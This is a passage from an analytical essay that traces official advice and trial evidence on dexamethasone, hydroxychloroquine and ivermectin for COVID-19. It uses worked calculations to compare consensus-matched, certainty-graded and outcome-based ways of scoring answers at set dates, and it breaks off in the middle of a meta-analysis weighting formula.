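Nobody could calculate a sensible sample size at the start of the pandemic. During the trial, a steering committee that had not seen the results calculated that the trial needed at least 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care. If a fifth of patients were dying, those numbers would give a 90% chance of detecting a four-percentage-point drop in mortality. The committee closed recruitment on 8 June 2020, when both groups were slightly above those sizes. By chance, the dexamethasone patients were 1.1 years older on average, so the investigators added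 an adjustment for age that was not in their first analysis plan.

Dexamethasone cut deaths overall, but its effect differed greatly between patients. The table gives the final results by patients' breathing support at trial entry. The last column is a simple subtraction and ignores the age adjustment.

| Support at entry | Deaths, dexamethasone | Deaths, usual care | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Difference per 1,000 patients |
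|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) | 121 fewer deaths |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) | 29 fewer deaths |
| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) | 38 more deaths |

On these figures, doctors would need to treat about eight patients on ventilators to prevent one death, or about 34 patients on oxygen alone. Among patients who needed neither, the death rate was higher with the drug, though the confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect. The pattern fits the biology reasonably well, since inflammation does most of its damage late in the illness and in the sickest people.

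*Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* notes two limits of the trial: the investigators put several levels of oxygen support into one group, and death rates under usual care were high. A hospital with lower death rates under usual care should expect dexamethasone to prevent fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

### From press release to guideline

The investigators announced the result in a press release on 16 June 2020, eleven days after reporting that hydroxychloroquine had failed in the same trial. The preprint followed on 22 June. On 25 June the NIH panel recommended dexamethasone for patients on ventilators or oxygen, without waiting for peer review. Penn Medicine's guideline summary lists the recommendation as strong for patients on ventilators and moderate for those on oxygen alone. The panel also strongly advised against the drug for patients who needed no oxygen,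 according to Patient Care's *NIH Dexamethasone Recommendations for Patients with COVID-19*.

The WHO changed its advice on 2 September, 72 days after the preprint. To gather more evidence in the meantime, its Rapid Evidence Appraisal for COVID-19 Therapies (REACT) group invited the investigators of registered steroid trials to agree on a joint protocol and pool their data. Wüstner and colleagues note that this let unfinished trials contribute, including some that had stopped after RECOVERY because their investigators no longer thought it ethical to withhold steroids.

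The WHO based its new guideline on a meta-analysis of seven trials. RECOVERY's 1,007 ventilated patients made up more than half of the 1,703 participants, so the analysis was not an independent check on RECOVERY. It also included trials of hydrocortisone and methylprednisolone, and *Immunotherapy Summary for Cytokine Storm in COVID-19* reports that the analysis found no evidence of more serious adverse events. If 414 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise die, as among RECOVERY's ventilated patients, the pooled relative risk of 0.80 means about 83 fewer deaths, compared with the 121 fewer that RECOVERY alone had suggested.

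The WHO now agreed with the NIH on whom to treat. It strongly recommended corticosteroids for severe and critical cases, based on moderate-certainty evidence, and conditionally recommended against them in milder cases.

### Positions and scores at the six dates

The claim being tested is that steroids reduce deaths among COVID-19 patients who need oxygen or a ventilator. The later outcome, y, is 1 because RECOVERY found fewer deaths in both groups and the other trials supported the result for the sickest patients.

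| Date | WHO | US body | Evidence on the claim | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2020 | Against | Against (CDC) | Weak and conflicting | 0.50 |
| 15 May 2020 | Against | Against (NIH) | Weak and conflicting | 0.50 |
| 15 July 2020 | Against | For (NIH) | Moderate, in favour | 0.80 |
| 31 December 2020 | For | For (NIH) | Moderate, in favour | 0.80 |
| 15 February 2021 | For | For (NIH) | Moderate, in favour | 0.80 |
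| 31 December 2021 | For | For (NIH) | Moderate, in favour | 0.80 |

Three of these entries took some judgement. The NIH panel had published nothing by 31 March, so the entry for that date uses the CDC's guidance instead. *Review of Pharmacotherapy Trialed for Management of the Coronavirus Disease-19* reports that the CDC initially recommended against steroids but gives no date, so the entry rests on the assumption that this guidance was in force by 31 March.

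On 15 May, the NIH panel had no position on steroids for ventilated patients with ARDS but advised against routine use in the other patients the claim covers. Those patients were probably the majority, since 79% of the patients who needed breathing support in RECOVERY were on oxygen alone. The entry is therefore "against".

The grade for 15 July is moderate, one level below where GRADE starts randomised trials, because the evidence came from a single, unblinded trial with preliminary results. The WHO's reviewers later chose the same grade, but anyone grading the evidence now knows that and may be influenced by it.

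In the next table, each cell gives the consensus-matched score, the certainty-graded score and the outcome score, in that order.

| Answer | 31 March and 15 May 2020 | 15 July 2020 | 31 December 2020, 15 February and 31 December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official-position | 1 / 0.84 / 0.19 | 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.59 | 1 / 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Evidence-graded | 0 / 1.00 / 0.75 | 0.5 / 1.00 / 0.96 | 1 / 1.00 / 0.96 |
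| Always-yes | 0 / 0.84 / 0.99 | 0.5 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 1 / 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Always-no | 1 / 0.84 / 0.19 | 0.5 / 0.51 / 0.19 | 0 / 0.51 / 0.19 |
| Always-unsure | 0 / 1.00 / 0.75 | 0 / 0.91 / 0.75 | 0 / 0.91 / 0.75 |

On the first two dates, consensus-matched scoring gives full marks to the answers that turned out worst and nothing to the rest. In July it can't separate a flat "no" from a flat "yes", because each matches the advice of one of the two bodies. This lasted for ten weeks after the NIH changed its advice. From September onwards the scheme works well, and the official-position answer scores slightly better on outcome than the evidence-graded one, because 0.9 is closer to the truth than 0.8.

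The WHO's early advice was against routine use of corticosteroids "outside of clinical trials", so a second calculation should treat that advice as "no position". This raises the official-position answer's certainty-graded score from 0.84 to 0.92 on the first two dates and from 0.75 to 0.95 in July. Its outcome score rises from 0.19 to 0.47 on the first two dates and from 0.59 to 0.87 in July. It still scores lower than the evidence-graded answer on all three dates.

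### The marks for 15 May 2020, worked in full

As of 15 May, no trial in COVID-19 patients had reported results. The ARDS trials and the Wuhan cohort favoured steroids, but the influenza studies and slower viral clearance counted against them. The published certainty grade for ARDS was low, although an accompanying remark described the evidence as very low. Because the evidence was weak and conflicting, q is 0.5.

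Both official bodies advised against corticosteroids, so the official-position answer gives a probability of 0.1. This counts as a "no", which matches both bodies and gets a consensus score of 1. Its certainty-graded score is 1 − (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.84, and its outcome score is 1 − (0.1 − 1)² = 0.19. The always-no answer also gives 0.1, so it gets the same scores.

The always-yes answer is 0.9, which matches neither body's position and so scores 0 for consensus. Its certainty-graded score is 1 − (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.84, the same as for the opposite answer, 0.1. Its outcome score is 1 − (0.9 − 1)² = 0.99, the highest of the five.

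The evidence-graded and always-unsure answers are both 0.5 on this date. They score 0 for consensus, because "unsure" does not match the official "no", and 1.00 for certainty. Their outcome score is 1 − (0.5 − 1)² = 0.75. The doctor's colleague who said "nobody knows, hold off" got full marks for consensus only because of the advice to hold off, which the numerical test does not include.

A different reading of the evidence would change q slightly. Someone who gave more weight to the influenza evidence might set q at 0.45, and someone who trusted the ARDS trials might set it at 0.55. Always-yes would then score 0.80 or 0.88, still much worse than answering 0.5.

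### Should a correct answer lose marks?

Certainty-graded scoring deducts the same 0.16 from the respondent who was right about steroids and the one who was wrong. This looks perverse, because a doctor who acted on the confident "yes" on 15 May would have given patients on ventilators a better chance of survival.

The defence is that an examiner marks a way of answering as well as a single answer. Suppose a respondent says 0.9 whenever the evidence is as mixed as it was in May. If half of such claims are true, the average outcome score is 0.59, against 0.75 for someone who says 0.5 every time. The bold respondent scores higher only if more than 70% of the claims are true, although the published evidence supports no better than even odds. Hydroxychloroquine also had a plausible mechanism and early enthusiasts. If training rewarded a confident "yes" on steroids because it proved right, it could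 encourage the same confidence about the next drug, where "yes" might be wrong.

Admitting uncertainty also had a practical use in May, because RECOVERY could randomise only patients whose doctors considered dexamethasone neither definitely right nor definitely wrong for them. Horby and colleagues report that 9,355 of the 11,303 recruits were eligible for dexamethasone. If every doctor had accepted the flat "yes" or the flat "no", the trial would have had nobody to randomise and the question would have stayed open longer.

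A good objection is that some people who favoured steroids were not guessing. *Potential benefits of precise corticosteroids therapy for severe 2019-nCoV pneumonia* (February 2020) argued for low doses and short courses in moderate or severe ARDS, and against steroids early in the illness. That is fairly close to what RECOVERY later supported. A specialist may learn something from treating patients that GRADE leaves out, and a scheme tied to published grades will mark that specialist down along with those who guessed. An examiner could tell the two apart only from a record of many predictions scored against outcomes.

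Doctors can use a drug without being sure it works, which answers another objection, that patients die while scientists wait for certainty. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign panel admitted that its evidence was poor and still suggested steroids for the sickest patients. A doctor could have said in May that steroids had about an even chance of helping, and that a short, low-dose course was worth trying in someone likely to die. A consensus rater who followed the WHO would have marked that answer wrong. Certainty-graded scoring gives it full marks because it scores the stated probability, not the decision to treat.

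The penalty seems justified, at least for marking answers on the day they are given. It is unfair to the occasional respondent with real insight, but a loss of 0.16 is modest, and an examiner who waived it for them would also have to waive it for everyone who guessed.

### How the wording changes the mark

Narrowing the claim to ventilated patients with ARDS changes the scores for 15 May, even though the respondents' answers and the available studies are the same. The NIH panel had no position on these patients, and the published grade, taken as labelled (low), gives a q of 0.65 in favour. The WHO's advice on viral pneumonia still applied. These settings match those for the invented drug Z, so the scores are the same. Under certainty-graded scoring, always-yes rises from 0.84 to 0.94 and always-no falls from 0.84 to 0.70. Under consensus-matched scoring, always-no falls from 1 to 0.5 and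 always-unsure rises from 0 to 0.5.

If the claim is widened to all hospital patients, it is true of RECOVERY as a whole, so a flat "yes" gets an outcome score of 0.99. But that "yes" is bad advice for the 24% of patients who were on neither oxygen nor a ventilator. The NIH's position on this wider claim after 25 June has no single code either, because the panel recommended steroids for some hospital patients and advised against them for others.

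The wider claim that "steroids lower deaths among hospital patients" also depends on the hospital's mix of patients. Suppose three-quarters of them need no oxygen and the rest need oxygen but not a ventilator. If RECOVERY's differences in death rates held exactly, giving everyone dexamethasone would cause about 21 more deaths per 1,000 patients, so the claim would be false for that hospital.

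## Hydroxychloroquine: authorised, then withdrawn

Official advice on hydroxychloroquine was more positive than the evidence justified, at least in the United States, whereas the spring 2020 advice on steroids was too negative. The drug treats malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, so doctors already knew its side effects. Much of the early research used chloroquine, an older malaria drug so similar that US regulators applied findings about one to the other.

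Early hope for chloroquine came from laboratory work. According to *Chloroquine and its derivatives in the management of COVID-19*, a review of the early literature, Wang and colleagues reported on 4 February 2020 that the drug stopped the virus from replicating in Vero E6 cells, a standard line from monkey kidneys. On 19 February, Gao and colleagues announced that it had done better than control treatment in more than 100 patients, but they did not release the data. Touret and colleagues urged caution on 5 March. The ten hospitals in Gao's report had followed different protocols, and some had compared the drug with a placebo, others with another antiviral or no treatment.

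A drug that works in a dish also has to reach the same concentration in a patient. Early papers argued that these drugs would, because they build up in the lungs. Pharmacologists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later found a mistake in this argument. The laboratory figures were for the drug in the fluid around the cells, so they should have been compared with free drug in a patient's blood plasma. The usual doses produced far too little free drug there, and a dose big enough to make up the difference would have been toxic. The FDA (2020) published this conclusion in June, so it was not available to anyone answering in March.

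### The Marseille study

The study that made the drug famous, *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19*, appeared online on 20 March 2020. Philippe Gautret and colleagues gave patients 600 mg of hydroxychloroquine a day and added azithromycin, an antibiotic, for six of them. The comparison group consisted of untreated patients from another centre and people who had refused the treatment. The outcome was whether a swab still contained virus on the sixth day. The review *Hydroxychloroquine and Coronavirus Disease 2019* reports that 70% of the treated patients were clear of it, against 12.5% of the comparison group.

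The 70% figure is based on 20 patients, but 26 had started the drug. Of the six the researchers left out, three had gone to intensive care, one had died, one had stopped because of side effects and one had recovered early. Patients who got much worse on the drug therefore did not count against it. In the comparison group, five of the 16 patients had no test on day six. The 12.5% reported for that group is two of 16, so the analysis must have counted all five as still infected.

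*A Bayesian reanalysis of the effects of hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin* measured how much these choices mattered. It used the Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a real effect than no effect. For hydroxychloroquine alone, the factor was about 11 on the original data. It fell to 4.35 when the reanalysis put back the patients who had deteriorated, and to about 2 when it also dropped the untested patients. If the untested patients were instead assumed to be clear of the virus, the data slightly favoured no effect.

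Even a flawless version of this study would have provided little evidence about deaths, because virus on a swab is only an indirect measure of what happens to the patient.

Science Integrity Digest's *Thoughts on the Gautret et al paper about hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin treatment* (2020) described the study's missing patients and mismatched groups on 24 March, a week before the first scoring date. In July the journal published a review that its owners had commissioned from Frits Rosendaal of Leiden University Medical Center, who called the study "nearly if not completely uninformative". Retraction Watch's *French hydroxychloroquine study has "major methodological shortcomings" and is "fully irresponsible"* (2020) reports that the society that co-owns the journal still decided not to retract the paper, partly for the sake of open debate. The journal's editor-in-chief was a co-author,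 although another editor had handled the peer review.

The journal's owners retracted the paper in December 2024, mostly over research ethics. They could not confirm that every patient had joined the study after its ethics approval, or settle whether patients should have given consent for the azithromycin. Three authors had also asked to have their names removed. One of them believed that the laboratories in Marseille and Nice had not run or read their tests in the same way. Five other authors disputed the retraction.

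The retraction hardly matters for marking answers. The study already deserved very little weight on 31 March 2020, and an examiner who waited for the journal to retract it would have trusted it for more than four years.

### Does an authorisation mean that a drug works?

On 28 March the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation for both drugs. It allowed doctors to give supplies from the national stockpile to certain hospital patients, according to the FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (2020).

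FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) explains the legal test for emergency authorisation. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. The product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. It must also be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", which requires less evidence than ordinary approval.

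The agency had little evidence. Its later memorandum lists the laboratory results, Gao's report, the Marseille study and guidelines from other countries, including China and Korea, that already covered the drugs. BioCentury's *Documents show minimal data supported FDA's authorization of malaria drugs for COVID-19* (2020) describes an internal FDA review, released after a lawsuit by BuzzFeed News, that stressed the need for controlled trials.

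The reference to other countries' guidelines is a problem for scoring by official consensus. If one authority relies on another, their two positions are weaker evidence than two independent opinions, and the score doesn't reflect this.

Read literally, the authorisation is a poor match for "yes, it works". If a disease kills many patients and a drug is cheap and fairly safe, a one-in-five chance of benefit might be enough for "may be effective". FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for Chloroquine Phosphate* (2020) said that some patients had improved on the drugs but that nobody knew whether the drugs were the reason. A fair translation of the authorisation into a probability that the drugs worked would be 0.5 or less.

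On the other hand, people respond to what an agency does as well as to its legal wording. By 22 May the stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million seven-day courses of hydroxychloroquine. A doctor or rater looking for the government's view could easily have concluded that it favoured the drug. The test's coding rule counts an authorisation as "for", and the scores below follow that rule, but this is the most doubtful entry in the hydroxychloroquine table.

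### A split among authorities

By late April, US doctors had conflicting advice from the FDA and the Infectious Diseases Society of America, a professional body. On 11 April the society had recommended the drugs only within a clinical trial and described the evidence as very low in certainty. The FDA's authorisation applied only when a patient could not join a trial, so it cautiously allowed the use that the society advised against.

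Wüstner and colleagues report that the NIH panel called for more studies in its first guideline, on 21 April. The panel also strongly advised against combining either drug with azithromycin outside a trial. The combination can trigger a dangerous heart rhythm by lengthening the QT interval, part of the heart's electrical cycle. Three days later the FDA warned against using the drugs outside hospitals and trials because of heart rhythm problems, but kept its authorisation for hospital patients.

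The WHO's guidance of 13 March did not mention chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine. Germany's first guideline for intensive care allowed them case by case. Brazil went much further and mandated treating patients with one of the two drugs. According to Science-Based Medicine, this mandate is why a Brazilian trial had no placebo group.

That trial was CloroCovid-19, which compared two doses of chloroquine in 81 patients with severe disease. Patients in the high-dose group got 600 mg twice a day for ten days. The others got 450 mg twice on the first day and once a day for the next four. The review *Current COVID-19 treatments* reports that by day 13, 16 of 41 patients on the high dose had died, against 6 of 40 on the low dose. The investigators stopped the high dose early. The groups differed in age, which accounts for some of the gap, and the trial had no untreated group, so it could not show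 whether the low dose was better or worse than no treatment. But the result counted against using a larger dose to solve the concentration problem. The NIH panel advised against high-dose chloroquine on 12 May, and on 27 May the WHO advised against giving either drug outside trials.

The best evidence on hydroxychloroquine itself came from a New York hospital on 7 May. In *Observational Study of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (2020), Geleris and colleagues started with 1,446 consecutive patients and excluded 70 who had died, gone onto a ventilator or gone home within a day. Of the remaining 1,376, 811 received the drug. The treated patients were already sicker, so the researchers used each patient's recorded characteristics to estimate their chance of getting the drug, then weighted the two groups by those estimates to make them comparable. The hazard ratio for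 death or ventilation was 1.04, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.32, which is compatible with anything from an 18% reduction in the hazard to a 32% increase. The researchers called for randomised trials.

Four days later, Rosenberg and colleagues reported no significant difference in deaths between patients who received hydroxychloroquine and those who did not, across 25 hospitals in the New York area. Tang and colleagues then randomised 150 patients in China and found that those on hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus no faster than the others. This removed much of the remaining support for the Marseille result.

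### The Surgisphere paper

On 22 May *The Lancet* published an analysis of more than 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals worldwide. Patients who received hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine died more often, and those who also received a macrolide antibiotic such as azithromycin died more often still. The data came from the company Surgisphere, whose founder was one of the paper's four authors. Aronson (2020) notes in *When I Use a Word . . . Retraction* that the result was believable because both types of drug can disturb the heart's rhythm.

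The WHO put trials of hydroxychloroquine on hold because of the paper, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*. The paper itself had called for urgent randomised trials. i-Base reported that other researchers soon questioned the dataset and asked whether unadjusted differences between patients could explain so large an effect.

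Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, the three authors from outside the company, then arranged an independent review. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing agreements with its clients, and the reviewers withdrew. The three wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (2020) that they could no longer vouch for the data. The retraction is dated 5 June, two weeks after the original paper was published.

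### RECOVERY, SOLIDARITY and the end of the authorisation

The same day, the RECOVERY investigators announced that hydroxychloroquine had failed. Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) give the final figures. Of 1,561 patients assigned to the drug, 421 died within 28 days (27.0%), against 790 of 3,155 under usual care (25.0%). The rate ratio was 1.09, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.23. (The preprint of July 2020 gave 0.96 as the lower end, and some summaries still quote that figure.)

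At the favourable end of that interval, the drug would save about seven lives per 1,000 patients. If that benefit is large enough to matter, this trial alone doesn't completely settle the question. But the other results also favoured usual care. Within 28 days, 59.6% of patients on the drug had left hospital alive, against 62.9% under usual care. Among patients not yet on a ventilator, 30.7% of those on the drug went on to need one or died, against 26.9% under usual care.

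SOLIDARITY, a WHO platform trial run in dozens of countries, found a ratio of 1.19 for deaths in hospital, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.59. The interval is wider because the comparison included fewer patients, 1,853 according to *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*. SOLIDARITY alone does not rule out a modest benefit.

Both trials used fairly high doses, which may have harmed patients whom a lower dose would have helped. This objection is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the original case for the drug as an antiviral, because the FDA's pharmacologists thought even the authorised doses were too low to act on the virus. They left open a separate effect on the immune system. *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* pooled 13 trials with total doses from 2,000 to 12,400 mg and found a relative risk of death at 30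 days of 1.08 (interval 1.00 to 1.16).

Observational studies continued to report more favourable results. In the summer of 2020, a team at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit reported death rates about 50% lower with hydroxychloroquine. But Matthew Herper of the news site STAT pointed out that the patients who received it were also more likely to receive steroids, which by then were known to save lives. In RECOVERY, 9.1% of the hydroxychloroquine group and 9.2% of the usual-care group received dexamethasone, so steroids could not have produced a difference between them.

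The FDA revoked its authorisation on 15 June, having concluded that the drugs were unlikely to be effective. Its memorandum cites the dosing analysis, the failure to replicate faster clearance of the virus, the RECOVERY result and the US treatment guidelines, which by then advised against the drugs outside trials. "Unlikely to be effective" is much closer to an ordinary "no" than the earlier "may be effective" was to an ordinary "yes".

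Doctors had learned almost nothing from the authorisation. They were asked to report their patients' outcomes, but by 26 May the government had received them for only 1,763 people. About 32% of the hydroxychloroquine patients had died, which shows little about whether the drug helped without a comparison group. Doctors learned far more from the RECOVERY trial, which randomised 4,716 patients.

The NIH panel extended its advice on 27 August and recommended against the drugs for all hospital patients. In December the WHO strongly recommended against them for COVID-19 of any severity. It relied on a meta-analysis of 30 trials with 10,921 participants, which found that hydroxychloroquine "probably" does not reduce deaths.

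### Positions and scores at the six dates

The claim is that hydroxychloroquine lowers deaths among patients hospitalised with COVID-19. The later outcome, y, is 0. The FDA serves as the US body because it had a position on all six dates.

| Date | WHO | FDA | Evidence on the claim | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2020 | No position | For | Very low, in favour | 0.55 |
| 15 May 2020 | No position | For | Very low, against | 0.45 |
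| 15 July 2020 | Against | Against | Moderate, against | 0.20 |
| 31 December 2020 | Against | Against | Moderate, against | 0.20 |
| 15 February 2021 | Against | Against | Moderate, against | 0.20 |
| 31 December 2021 | Against | Against | Moderate, against | 0.20 |

No published grade exists for March. The studies were observational, badly biased and measured the wrong outcome, so the only defensible grade is very low. In May the New York studies suggested little or no effect, which counts against a claim of benefit, but confounding and wide intervals keep the grade very low. The July grade is moderate, for the same reasons as with dexamethasone. From December the grade is also moderate, because the word "probably" in the meta-analysis indicates moderate certainty. Rating the later evidence as high would set q at 0.05 and leave the order of the five answers nearly unchanged.

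The cells give consensus-matched, certainty-graded and outcome scores, in that order.

| Answer | 31 March 2020 | 15 May 2020 | Each of the four later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official-position | 0.5 / 0.94 / 0.47 | 0.5 / 0.90 / 0.47 | 1 / 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Evidence-graded | 0.5 / 1.00 / 0.70 | 0.5 / 1.00 / 0.80 | 1 / 1.00 / 0.96 |
| Always-yes | 0.5 / 0.88 / 0.19 | 0.5 / 0.80 / 0.19 | 0 / 0.51 / 0.19 |
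| Always-no | 0 / 0.80 / 0.99 | 0 / 0.88 / 0.99 | 1 / 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Always-unsure | 0.5 / 1.00 / 0.75 | 0.5 / 1.00 / 0.75 | 0 / 0.91 / 0.75 |

In the spring, consensus-matched scoring gives a flat "yes" the same mark as an honest "nobody knows", and gives no marks to a flat "no", which turned out to be right. Certainty-graded scoring also ranks the flat "no" last in March, because the little evidence available leaned towards the drug. Scored against the eventual outcome, the evidence-graded answer for March gets 0.70, slightly less than the 0.75 for always answering "unsure". Reading the studies was therefore a small disadvantage in March, though it had become a small advantage by May. From July both schemes reward the right answer.

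Much of the spring result depends on how the authorisation is coded. If "may be effective" counts as no position, then neither body had a position on the first two dates. The official-position answer becomes 0.5, its outcome score rises from 0.47 to 0.75, and consensus-matched scoring gives full marks to the three uncertain answers and none to either flat answer. Consensus-matched scoring then works about as well as certainty-graded scoring. Using the NIH panel instead of the FDA gives the same result for 15 May. The case against consensus-matched scoring is therefore weaker here than for steroids, because the error in the answer key comes mainly from treating an authorisation as a belief that the drug works.

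In July, the WHO advised using the drugs only in trials. If that also counts as no position, the official-position answer for July scores 0.5 for consensus, 0.95 for certainty and 0.87 on outcome. The December recommendation had no exception for trials, so the scores for the last three dates don't change.

### An answer built on the Surgisphere data

Suppose that on 28 May someone answers, "No. A study of 96,000 patients shows that it kills people." We can treat this as a probability of 0.05 that the drug lowers deaths. A more careful respondent considers that the same study is observational and says 0.35.

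Consensus-matched scoring counts both answers as "no". They match the WHO's new advice but not the FDA's authorisation, so each scores 0.5. Both positions were still in place after the retraction on 5 June, so the same answers would still have scored 0.5. A rater who followed only the WHO would have given both answers full marks before and after the retraction.

Under certainty-graded scoring, the score depends on how much the examiner trusted the paper. Observational evidence starts at low certainty, which gives a q of 0.35. The confident answer then scores 0.91 and the careful one 1.00. Once the paper is removed from the evidence, q returns to 0.45 and the scores become 0.84 and 0.99. An examiner who rated the evidence moderate because of the large number of patients would have set q at 0.20, and both answers would have scored 0.98.

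GRADE's low starting rating for observational studies therefore limited the damage, but that rating was unrelated to the paper's real fault. Assessors usually check whether researchers measured the right things in comparable patients, and they assume that the patients exist. That assumption also failed for some ivermectin research. An examiner who had noticed the early criticism could have discounted the paper before 5 June, but the scoring formula doesn't require this.

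The confident answer has an outcome score of almost 1 because hydroxychloroquine turned out not to lower deaths. None of the three scores shows that the answer was right for a bad reason. The answer also included a second claim, that the drug kills, which RECOVERY did not establish. An examiner would have to score that claim separately, and the pooled interval from 1.00 to 1.16 still leaves it in some doubt.

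### Treatment and prevention are different claims

A drug that does not help patients already in hospital might still keep a healthy person from falling ill, because there would be much less virus to suppress. The statement "Hydroxychloroquine does not work against COVID-19" does not distinguish between treatment and prevention.

Boulware and colleagues tested hydroxychloroquine as prevention after exposure in a trial published on 3 June 2020. They gave the drug or a placebo to 821 people who had been in contact with someone with COVID-19. In the drug group 11.8% became ill, compared with 14.3% in the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The FDA noted in its memorandum that participants mostly reported their own symptoms, with few laboratory tests to confirm them. The result was inconclusive and leaned slightly towards benefit, but many people took it as proof that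 the drug does not prevent infection.

The later COPCOV trial, published in 2024, randomised 4,652 people to hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, or to a placebo, to test the drugs before exposure. The relative risk of COVID-19 with symptoms was 0.85 (interval 0.72 to 1.00). The investigators then pooled this result with those of similar trials and found a relative risk of 0.80 (interval 0.71 to 0.91), or about a fifth fewer cases. Nobody in COPCOV became severely ill, so the trial provides no useful evidence about deaths.

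Whether hydroxychloroquine helps people who are ill at home is a separate question. In *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine*, 7 of 190 patients on the drug went into hospital or died, against 6 of 194 under usual care, which is too few to show whether the drug made a difference. Patients on the drug recovered sooner, after a median of seven days instead of nine, but they knew what they were taking, and that can affect how soon people say they feel better.

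None of this changes the score table, which covers a claim about deaths in hospital. It would change the scores for a claim such as "taking hydroxychloroquine before exposure lowers the chance of falling ill with COVID-19". If a reduction of a fifth is large enough to matter, y for that claim is probably 1. The always-no answer's outcome score would then fall from 0.99 to 0.19, and a respondent who had carried over a confident "no" from the hospital trials would also score lower.

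## Ivermectin: small trials, withdrawn data and disputed grades

By early 2021, supporters of ivermectin could point to many randomised trials and to pooled analyses in which the drug cut deaths by well over half. Official bodies stayed cautious, and later trials supported their caution. But two teams that graded much the same evidence in mid-2021 gave certainty ratings two levels apart, which is a serious problem for scoring answers by certainty of evidence.

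### The laboratory result and the dose problem

As with hydroxychloroquine, interest in ivermectin began with a study of infected cells. In early April 2020, Caly and colleagues in Australia reported that the drug stopped the new coronavirus from replicating. According to *Personalized therapy*, a review of candidate drugs, they exposed infected cells to 5 micromolar ivermectin, and a day later the cells had released 93% less virus. The drug was cheap, and doctors knew it well as a treatment for parasites. Chaccour, Hammann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Ivermectin and COVID-19* that more than 2.5 billion doses had been distributed over 30 years.

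A normal dose of ivermectin produces concentrations in patients far below those that inhibit the virus in cell culture. NIH's *The COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines Panel’s Statement on the Use of Ivermectin* (2021) cites studies suggesting that people might need up to 100 times the approved dose to match the effect in cells. Ivermectin seems to build up in the lungs, but the predicted levels there were still far below 2 micromolar, the concentration that halves the virus's replication in culture. Some supporters proposed that the drug worked by reducing inflammation instead.

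Some governments promoted ivermectin without waiting for trials. *Ivermectin for preventing and treating COVID‐19* (Popp, Stegemann and colleagues, 2021) reports that health officials in Bolivia and Peru recommended the drug in May 2020 without supplying evidence, and that Brazilian municipalities promoted it for prevention. In some countries so many people were taking it that researchers had trouble testing it.

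### From "against" to "insufficient data" and back

In August 2020 the NIH panel recommended against ivermectin outside clinical trials. On 8 December Pierre Kory called the drug a "miracle" before a US Senate committee. Kory was president of the Front Line COVID-19 Critical Care Alliance (FLCCC), a group of doctors who promoted ivermectin. The panel heard Kory and colleagues on 6 January 2021. Eight days later it said there were "insufficient data" to recommend for or against the drug.

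The panel explained that most of the trials were small and that they used different doses. In some, doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug. Many patients also took other medicines, including steroids, so nobody could tell which drug had helped. Some reports did not describe clearly how ill the patients were or what the researchers had measured.

The Hospitalist, a US medical newspaper, described the change as leaving the decision to doctors and their patients. It also noted that ivermectin now had the same neutral rating as monoclonal antibodies, which the FDA had authorised for emergency use. A reader could easily take that as permission to use ivermectin. The FLCCC was grateful that the panel had dropped its advice against the drug, but called neutrality unacceptable while thousands of Americans were dying each day.

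The panel's view of the evidence may have changed less than its advice. NIH's director wrote in a letter to Senator Ron Johnson (2021) that the data "remain insufficient". Yet under consensus-matched scoring, a flat "no" matched the panel's position on 13 January but not on 14 January.

Other bodies advised doctors to use ivermectin for COVID-19 only in trials. The European Medicines Agency did so on 22 March 2021 and the WHO on 31 March. Merck, which makes the drug, had already said that it saw "no meaningful evidence" of benefit.

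In 2020 the FDA warned people not to take ivermectin products meant for animals. In 2021 it told the public not to use the drug for COVID-19 at all, most famously in an August tweet reminding readers that they were not horses or cows. It agreed in 2024 to delete the tweet to settle a lawsuit brought by doctors. A warning like that addresses the danger of self-medication and does not indicate how strong the evidence is.

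The NIH panel returned to advising against ivermectin outside trials on 29 April 2022. The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, attributes the change to negative results in recent placebo-controlled trials and to doctors now having other drugs that worked, but only the first reason is evidence about ivermectin.

### How small trials added up to a large effect

In January 2021 Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool and colleagues posted a meta-analysis of ivermectin trials. Six of the trials had data on deaths in moderate or severe disease, and their pooled relative risk was 0.25 (interval 0.12 to 0.52). Kory and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 0.13. In June, Bryant and colleagues pooled 15 trials and found a relative risk of 0.38 (interval 0.19 to 0.73), or 62% fewer deaths.

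The most influential trial in these analyses was an Egyptian one that Elgazzar and colleagues had posted as a preprint in November 2020. Among its patients with severe disease, 2 of 100 on ivermectin died, against 20 of 100 in the comparison group. An Iranian trial by Niaee and colleagues also reported a very large difference.

A few such results can dominate a meta-analysis because a trial's weight depends heavily on how many people died in it. In the simplest method, the weight is 1 divided by the variance of the logarithm of the relative risk. If a of n patients die on the drug and c of m die in the comparison group, that variance is roughly

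1/a − 1/n + 1/c − 1/m

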